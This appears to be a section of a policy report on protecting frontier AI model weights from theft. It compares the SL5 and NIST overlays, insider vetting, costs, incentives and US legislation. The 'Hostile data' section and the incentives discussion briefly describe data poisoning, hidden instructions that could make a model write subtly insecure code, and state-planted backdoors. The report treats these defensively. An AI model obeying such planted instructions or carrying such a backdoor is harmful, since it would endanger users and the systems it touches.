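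The SL5 draft would make repairs inside the enclave slower because engineers couldn't open a session on a faulty server to troubleshoot it. This matters in clusters that fail as often as Meta's. A developer could sign diagnostic tools in advance, but difficult faults require tests that haven't been written yet.

Standards also become outdated. NIST took a year to finalize its draft supercomputing overlay, and Anthropic released at least three versions of Opus in that time. Most of the overlay applies regardless of which model is running. New chips are more of a problem, because the SL5 draft tells developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and Nvidia releases a new generation every year. Neither document sets a time limit for approving a major change.

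### Cluster design

The two overlays take some of the same controls in opposite directions.

| Control | NIST's supercomputing draft | SL5 draft, inside a weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit, SC-8(1) | Optional inside the system if a private network replaces it | Required on every link between accelerators |
| Approved software only, CM-7(5) | May be impractical, because users bring their own programs | Required, with signatures that the accelerator checks |

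NIST's overlay works with existing hardware, so operators can follow it now. The task force's protections require accelerators that chipmakers don't yet sell. These accelerators would help secure the fabric, which no firewall can inspect, by checking each other's identity before exchanging data. They would also limit the damage from a compromised server, which couldn't read their memory.

Today's chips can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest two ways to prevent this. Firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, an idea from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the developer could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together. The second approach doesn't need the chipmaker's help, but engineers would have to redo much of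 the work whenever they changed how the model computes. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach is practical for real training.

NIST's draft overlay handles the management plane better than the 43 SL5 controls do. It limits access to administrators and calls for an approved access path separate from the one for ordinary users. None of the SL5 controls deals with the management plane specifically, though the larger baseline they are meant to build on should cover much of it.

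### Copies of the weights

Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of replicated weights because their network doesn't serve the public. A developer may run several weight enclaves, each in one building, but can't connect them directly. A developer serving a model from 30 sites on three companies' clouds couldn't meet the draft's requirements without dropping most of its customers.

This is consistent with the authors' view that the most capable models will be most valuable inside the company, but it leaves out the models that developers sell, which may also be worth stealing. The company also sets the threshold for a covered model, so it has a commercial reason to put that threshold just above the next model it wants to sell. RAND's separate design for a highly secure serving facility addresses some of these problems.

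The nearest thing to a standard for copies of model weights in other companies' data centers comes from a vendor. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE has published a Weight Custody Manifest, meant to tie a model's weights to approved machines. The public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it can show how the software makes its decisions but not whether the hardware would withstand a technician with physical access.

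Whether training across several sites can be secured is also an open question. The isolated network can link buildings through two encryptors in series, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even this would keep a leading state out of a long-distance connection, and they ask for evidence either way.

### People

The SL5 draft gives developers a vetting scheme they can start without a government contract, which removes the eight-month wait for a clearance. It leaves open how to screen noncitizens and staff in other countries to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it proposes. Many frontier researchers live in California, so whether the scheme works at all could depend on that state's law.

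The isolated network and its rooms would help prevent some thefts of ideas, including those that use hidden recorders like the one at OpenAI or uploads to a personal cloud account like Ding's. But they can't stop a researcher from taking knowledge to a competitor. The draft's post-employment limits apply only to people at the top vetting level, and California courts might not enforce them.

The other standards cover personnel much less thoroughly. NIST's supercomputing draft adds special training for users and administrators and suggests using assessors who know supercomputers, but it leaves the catalog's screening controls unchanged.

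### Spies who pass the background check

A state that can spend $1 billion can prepare an agent with a clean record, or bribe or threaten an employee who has already passed background checks. RAND's experts rated both methods as very likely to bring such a state closer to the model weights. A private employer also can't search intelligence files, so it may miss a foreign connection that a government would find.

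Thiergart and colleagues largely agree. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of clearances, describe private vetting as "inherently limited", and say that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program that would include personnel and facility security. The other proposal is to assume that some vetting will fail and require two people for anything important.

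How much that helps depends heavily on the number of custodians. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of recruiting any custodian it approaches, and each result is independent. With 20 custodians, its chance of recruiting at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If a theft needs two of them, the chance falls to

1 − 0.9²⁰ − (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 61%.

With only five custodians, it falls to

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 8%.

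If better vetting halved the 10%, the state would still have a 26% chance against the group of 20, so in this example shrinking the group helps more than better vetting. A real state wouldn't approach all 20, since any of them might report it, and the 10% is a guess. But the calculation suggests that the rule on escorts is a serious flaw, because it pushes the developer to put more people in the top level. The draft also requires only one of the two approvers to be a custodian, so the state has more people to choose from for the other.

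Accreditation has the same weakness. A chief security officer who approves the company's own building has at least as strong a conflict of interest as the firms that cloud companies hire for FedRAMP. That officer also works for executives who may be racing a competitor. The document also lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. It probably gives some, if an outsider can later check the work. According to the July workshop's agenda, SL5 staff have since turned the facility rules into a separate overlay, AI705, but it isn't clear from the overlay's title who would do the accrediting.

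### Hostile data that looks normal

An isolated network still needs data from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions or poisoned examples in that data. The poisoned examples might make a model write subtly insecure code. The draft treats such material like malicious software. All outside data, including any images, code and configuration files a model might read, first goes to a physically separate staging area, where detection software screens it.

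No one has shown that such screening works against a skilled attacker, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require developers to keep samples of the attacks they find and to record which version of the detector checked each piece of data, so that they can scan it again with a better one. They also require developers to fund research on detection, but don't claim that it will produce the necessary breakthrough.

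The staging area does have value without a good detector, since it forces everything through one place and leaves a record. But people review only what the software has flagged, or even just a sample of that, so the attacks that fool the software never reach a person. Reviewing much more is impractical. If a training set has a billion documents and the detector flags one in a thousand, a reviewer who spends a minute on each would need

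1,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 hours,

or about eight years of full-time work. Developers may get more protection from measures that assume some poison gets in, such as testing the finished model and limiting what it can do. The confined machines for experiments are a step in that direction.

### Faults inherited from the catalog

The SL5 draft reprints text from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog for most of its controls and adds to it. A critic could reasonably object that the catalog is a poor starting point for a standard meant to stop the world's best spies. It did not prevent the theft of Microsoft's signing key, and Stevens and colleagues found 148 problems in three US standards, one of them largely based on SP 800-53.

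The draft gives three reasons for using an overlay on SP 800-53: the catalog is well tested and the usual choice for high-security organizations, companies that already follow it can adopt an overlay more easily, and an overlay shows clearly what is new. The second and third reasons are good. The first is weaker, because the OPM and Microsoft cases show that the catalog has faced many real attacks but not that it stopped them. Still, the most important protections in the draft, such as the enclave's speed limit, come from the task force's analysis of the attacker and would be just as strong in another format.

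The draft seems to keep at least one old fault, in how it handles signing keys. Enclaves run only signed code, so anyone who steals the signing key can run any code next to the weights. For signing, the draft refers to SC-12, the catalog's general control on cryptographic keys, and adds nothing to it. It calls for hardware protection of the accelerators' own keys and suggests two-person approval for operations with keys that protect covered models. But it doesn't require the developer to replace the signing key on a schedule or to use a different one for each enclave. Both requirements are close to measures that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended after the 2023 email theft, and a later version could add them in a few lines.

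The values missing from the draft catalog are harder to fix. Where the draft gives no value, the organization chooses its own, including how often to test whether someone can get the weights out. The speed limit has to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but the developer decides what is acceptable, so one company might choose a month and another three years. The draft lists the right limit as an open question because it depends on the model's size and on the attacker. Setting a minimum time for copying a full set of weights, such as one year, would account for the model's size, and an assessor could check it by dividing the size of the weights by the speed limit.

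## Cost, incentives and enforcement

To ensure that a thief would need at least a year to copy its weights, a developer has to buy special hardware, rebuild rooms and accept slower research. Much of the benefit goes to other people, since a stolen model can harm many who never used it. Public cost figures are poor, and most of them cover getting permission to sell to the government, which is much cheaper than reaching SL5.

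### What an authorization costs

The agencies and cloud companies in GAO's review put the cost of a FedRAMP authorization anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The Defense Department has also projected a total for CMMC, its program for checking contractors' security. In the projections that Jivoo quotes, contractors and other outside organizations would pay about $4 billion a year, averaged over 20 years, and the government about $10 million. The law firm briefing Hunton's *New cybersecurity assessment requirements for defense contractors are here* says the program affects more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, so the average is

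$4 billion ÷ 337,000 ≈ $11,900 a year.

Costs vary widely among contractors because some only have to assess themselves while others need an outside assessor. DefenseScoop notes that the estimates for the two lower CMMC levels cover assessment, certification and affirmation, but not the security controls. The controls probably cost a small company with no security staff much more than the assessment. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

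### What SL5 costs

Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need "tens of billions" in funding but gives no breakdown. Part of that money would buy chips and power equipment that an ordinary cluster also needs. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion. There seems to be no public figure for the extra cost of shielding, guards and specially designed chips, so these could account for a small part of the total or most of it.

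Delay may cost more than any of the paperwork. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that stands idle for 30 days while it waits for approval wastes

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $144 million.

Secrecy rules also cost money by slowing research. If a developer has 5,000 employees at an assumed cost of $500,000 each per year, and the rules slow them by 5%, it loses $125 million a year, and more if a rival gets ahead.

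| Cost | Authorization for federal use | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and paperwork | Tens of thousands of dollars to millions for FedRAMP | No public figure, though the current draft lets the company accredit itself |
| Buildings and hardware | Mostly changes to the product, with no official total | Tens of billions for full-scale facilities, including ordinary data center costs |
| Slower research | Small, since research usually lies outside the authorization boundary | Unmeasured |
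| Idle accelerators | Small, since commercial customers can use the service during the review | $144 million a month in the example, if the cluster has to wait for approval |
| Delayed products | Government sales lost during the review | Commercial sales lost if the best models stay off public networks |

Congress has tried to reduce costly delays at the Pentagon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), one section of the act sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services. The timelines help vendors with military customers but don't help with training clusters.

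### Why a developer may spend too little

Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their AI systems. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. If someone steals a model and secretly uses it to hack power companies, the developer still has its own copy and may not lose any customers.

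Suppose a security measure costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1.5 billion and everyone else $3 billion. On average, the measure saves the developer

0.10 × $1.5 billion = $150 million a year,

so a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it. Counting everyone's losses, it saves

0.10 × ($1.5 billion + $3 billion) = $450 million a year,

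which is more than twice its price. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the harm to outsiders well. But some measures will fall into this gap whenever a theft would do serious harm to people other than the owner.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that stops to secure its cluster may release its next model after a rival that didn't. Mitch and colleagues point out that a company may hold back on security if it believes its competitors are doing the same, and they cite former employees who described a lax approach at leading developers. Even if every company would prefer a strict rule that applied to all of them, each might refuse to tighten security first.

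Nevo found little in the companies' published plans to suggest otherwise. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures for similarly dangerous models. Both companies may have done more than they promised, and their published plans may change.

Other industries provide some evidence that self-assessment works badly without enforcement. Mitch and colleagues describe how some US electric utilities failed to follow voluntary reliability standards until a 2005 law gave the industry's own standards body the power to penalize them. Health care organizations once mostly assessed themselves, and when the government began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defense contractors also vouched for their own security, and a 2019 audit found some without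 multi-factor authentication. But the health and defense rules protect other people's information, and an AI developer has more reason to guard its own most valuable product.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

In the example above, the developer would buy the measure without a rule requiring it if a theft cost it $2.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion. Frontier developers also have the money and specialists to protect themselves, and a publicized theft would embarrass them in front of customers and investors. Several have promised in published security frameworks to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable.

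This argument is fairly convincing when the thieves are criminals or competitors, who would probably sell the stolen model or build a rival product with it. It is weaker when the thief is a state that keeps the theft secret. Anonymous reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and industrial spies, fit this pattern but are weak evidence.

Rules also cost small companies proportionally more. A $3 million authorization is 30% of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, and 0.03% for a company that earns $10 billion. According to Mitch and colleagues, many firms with fewer than 50 employees say the rules on classified information and defense cybersecurity keep them out of government work. A large developer might welcome an expensive rule that its smaller competitors can't afford. Regulators can avoid much of this problem by exempting companies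 whose models no foreign state would spend $10 million to steal.

Strict US rules could also help foreign developers that don't have to follow them. That is a real drawback, but theft helps those developers too, and rules that prevented it would take away one of their cheapest ways to catch up.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of getting developers to improve their security: a new law, an extension of FedRAMP, a consortium of AI companies that certifies its own members, and voluntary cooperation, in which the government offers standards, intelligence, simulated attacks and help with vetting.

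| Model | Security | Coverage | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | High | All developers of high-risk models | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Developers that want government business | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Developers that choose to join | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low, in selected areas | Developers that work with the government | Light |

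These ratings are judgments informed by case studies of existing US regimes and by 17 interviews between January and March 2025, few of them with current employees of AI developers. Some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The ratings also aren't entirely consistent, since the same study elsewhere calls the burden of industry certification moderate.

The proposed mandate aims for roughly SL3 and SL4. The voluntary federal-use scheme sets a higher standard on paper, because the highest of its three tiers, for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, requires the equivalent of SL5. Its overall security rating is still lower because few developers would need the top tier, and the government would be tempted to relax the terms for a model it badly wanted.

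The mandate's coverage depends on how much computing went into training. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to defend against foreign states and let government teams attack their systems. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, they would face yearly audits, and below that they would register their models and certify themselves. Mitch and colleagues offer these thresholds only as an illustration, but the lower one looks far too low. If an accelerator does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²³ operations take

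10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69,000 accelerator-hours, or about $140,000.

The middle tier would cover training runs that cost between $140,000 and $140 million. Yearly audits are a lot to ask of a company at the bottom of that range.

Large developers might find the suggested fines affordable. Fines for the most serious violations would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach the $200 million cap after 38 days. If real compliance cost more than that, the company could choose to pay the fine instead. The regulator's power to suspend training is a stronger threat. Idling 100,000 accelerators costs nearly $5 million a day in the earlier example, with no cap, and it lets competitors catch up.

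An industry consortium would have neither power. It could expel a member and publish the reason, but a developer that expected to fail could stay out. Its advantage would be expertise, since engineers who run large clusters know which controls would prevent theft and which would only disrupt training. They might also be more willing to follow their own rules than a regulator's.

### Three sections of the 2026 defense act

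Congress hasn't passed the mandate, but three sections of its annual defense policy law for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, address AI security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Defense Department's own use of AI, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers the department's contractors, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance.

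| Section | Whom it binds | Threats it names | How it treats costs | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | The Defense Department | Model tampering, data leaks, malicious prompts, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply chain attacks | No rule for weighing them | Policy by June 16, 2026, and report to Congress by August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | The department, which must write contract rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it | Insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft | The department must weigh slower AI development against the security benefits | Progress update by June 16, 2026, but none for the rules themselves |
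| 6601 | The NSA | Theft and sabotage by foreign states | No rule for weighing them | None |

Section 1513 could matter most to developers, because it covers much more than the government's data. It applies to any AI system the department acquires, including its weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop it. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, and FedRAMP has no comparable requirement.

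But the section applies to the systems the department buys, so a developer's next model, which may be the one a foreign state most wants, isn't clearly covered until the department acquires it.

There seems to be no public confirmation that the department met the June and August deadlines. The section 1513 update and the section 1512 report go to congressional committees, and the law doesn't require the department to publish them, so the lack of confirmation doesn't show that it missed the deadlines. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a legal analysis, doubt that the department will weigh costs evenly. They contrast Congress's balancing rule with the statement in the January memo on AI strategy that "speed wins", and suggest that Congress may have to press for a serious analysis.

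Contract rules can also be slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final only in the autumn of 2025. That took nearly six years, in which Anthropic, at its recent pace, would release about 35 versions of Opus.

### The certification program that section 1513 builds on

Congress told the department to implement the new AI requirements, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing frameworks such as CMMC. Seven months later, in July 2026, the department suspended the next phase of CMMC. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that contractors would keep assessing themselves but wouldn't need the outside certifications that the department had planned to require from November 10.

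The Pentagon paused its cyber audit rule largely because of cost. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited prohibitive prices and a shortage of assessors. The department then asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses, according to *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026). More than half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because these companies would have had to pay for the audits. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

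The suspension leaves contractors with self-assessment and some government-led reviews. The department had required outside assessors because self-assessment failed in the 2019 audit. The pause may still be reasonable for a 40-person machine shop, but it's a poor precedent for frontier developers, which are few and rich enough that neither the number of assessors nor the price should be an obstacle.

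A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would add requirements for companies with defense AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it.

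The bill's requirements are mainly about reporting, and its security guidance is voluntary. A thief may need only hours to copy a model, so a report within 72 hours would probably come too late to stop the theft, though it could help the government warn other developers about the method. The access lists might improve security more, because a developer that has to name everyone who can read its weights has a reason to give fewer people access.

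### Nevo's proposal for a publicly supported sprint

Fines and contract rules both assume that developers could reach the required security level if they tried. Nevo argues that developers can't yet reach SL5, and that the United States would need years to protect its AI systems from the most capable states, even if national security depended on it tomorrow. Nevo proposes a government program lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating the defense, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies.

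The program would pay for things that no single developer is likely to buy, such as chips that resist physical tampering, tools that find or rewrite insecure code, and maps of the AI hardware supply chain. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and deception in an operation that commercial testers can't fully imitate.

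For buildings, Nevo proposes three stages:

1. Agencies study whether they can convert existing sites and what legal powers they need.
2. The Defense or Energy Department builds small pilot facilities that serve models but don't train them.
3. The government and industry build full-scale SL5 data centers, which the government owns and runs through partnerships like those behind the Energy Department's national laboratories.

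A pilot site could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training, so it would have some value even if the full-scale sites are never built.

The main argument for the sprint is that the government and developers could prepare the tools and buildings now and decide later whether to use them, so the program needn't slow AI development today. Preparing early matters because the work takes so long. If construction takes three years and a sudden advance makes a model worth spending $1 billion to steal, a developer that starts building that day is exposed for three years. A developer with a facility ready might be exposed for six months, the SL5 Task Force's target for switching over.

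A developer might keep its weights in a faster, more convenient cluster even if an SL5 site were available, and Nevo leaves open whether the government should require, reward or just allow the move. Public money does improve the incentives. In the earlier example, the measure cost $200 million and saved the developer $150 million. A subsidy of just over $50 million would make it worth buying for the developer, and the public would avoid an average of $300 million a year in harm.

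Taxpayers may fairly ask why they should subsidize some of the richest companies in the world. The case for public funding is strongest for research that every developer can use and for simulated attacks that only a government can run. It is weaker for guards, shielding and locks at a site that serves one company's commercial customers. A mandate would instead make the company and its customers pay for these. Government ownership would also give officials physical control over the machines that run private companies' most valuable models, and some developers would refuse to accept that.

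### A developer that sells nothing to the government

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, sells it only to private companies and has no federal contracts.

| Option | Effect on this developer |
|---|---|
| Government mandate | Full obligations once its training runs pass the threshold |
| Authorization for federal use, section 1513 or the Senate bill | No direct obligation |
| Section 1512 | None |
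| Industry certification | Obligations only if it joins, with some pressure from customers to do so |
| Voluntary collaboration or section 6601 | Advice and possibly testing, which it can decline |
| Nevo's sprint | Better tools and perhaps space in a secure facility, with no duty to use them |

A large AI developer could plausibly end up with no defense contracts. Vincent recounts that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight companies and left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Section 1513 wouldn't bind a developer without defense contracts, however much a foreign state wanted its weights. A strict contract rule could also lead a developer with large commercial sales to give up its defense contracts, since losing them might cost less than the security.

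The Pentagon's security requirements would indirectly affect some companies that have no government contracts. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's purchasing power to shape security standards in the general market. A cloud company that rebuilds its data centers for a defense contract may offer the same protection to all its customers, and a chipmaker that adds a security feature for one large buyer will probably sell it to others. The NSA's guidance could also help, but the agency can keep it classified, and companies without government contracts may have nobody cleared to read it.

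California and New York have passed transparency rules that apply to frontier developers whether or not they have government contracts, but Basumallik and colleagues compare these rules to federal provisions that set no substantive thresholds. Such rules can expose a company's weak plan without requiring a better one.

A developer that uses its best model only for its own research is even harder to influence, because that model has no customers who could demand a certificate and no agency is buying it. Of the options above, only the mandate would bind this developer, and only if the regulator could detect a large training run that the company hadn't registered. Purchases of chips and electricity would provide some evidence, since a cluster of 100,000 accelerators is difficult to hide.
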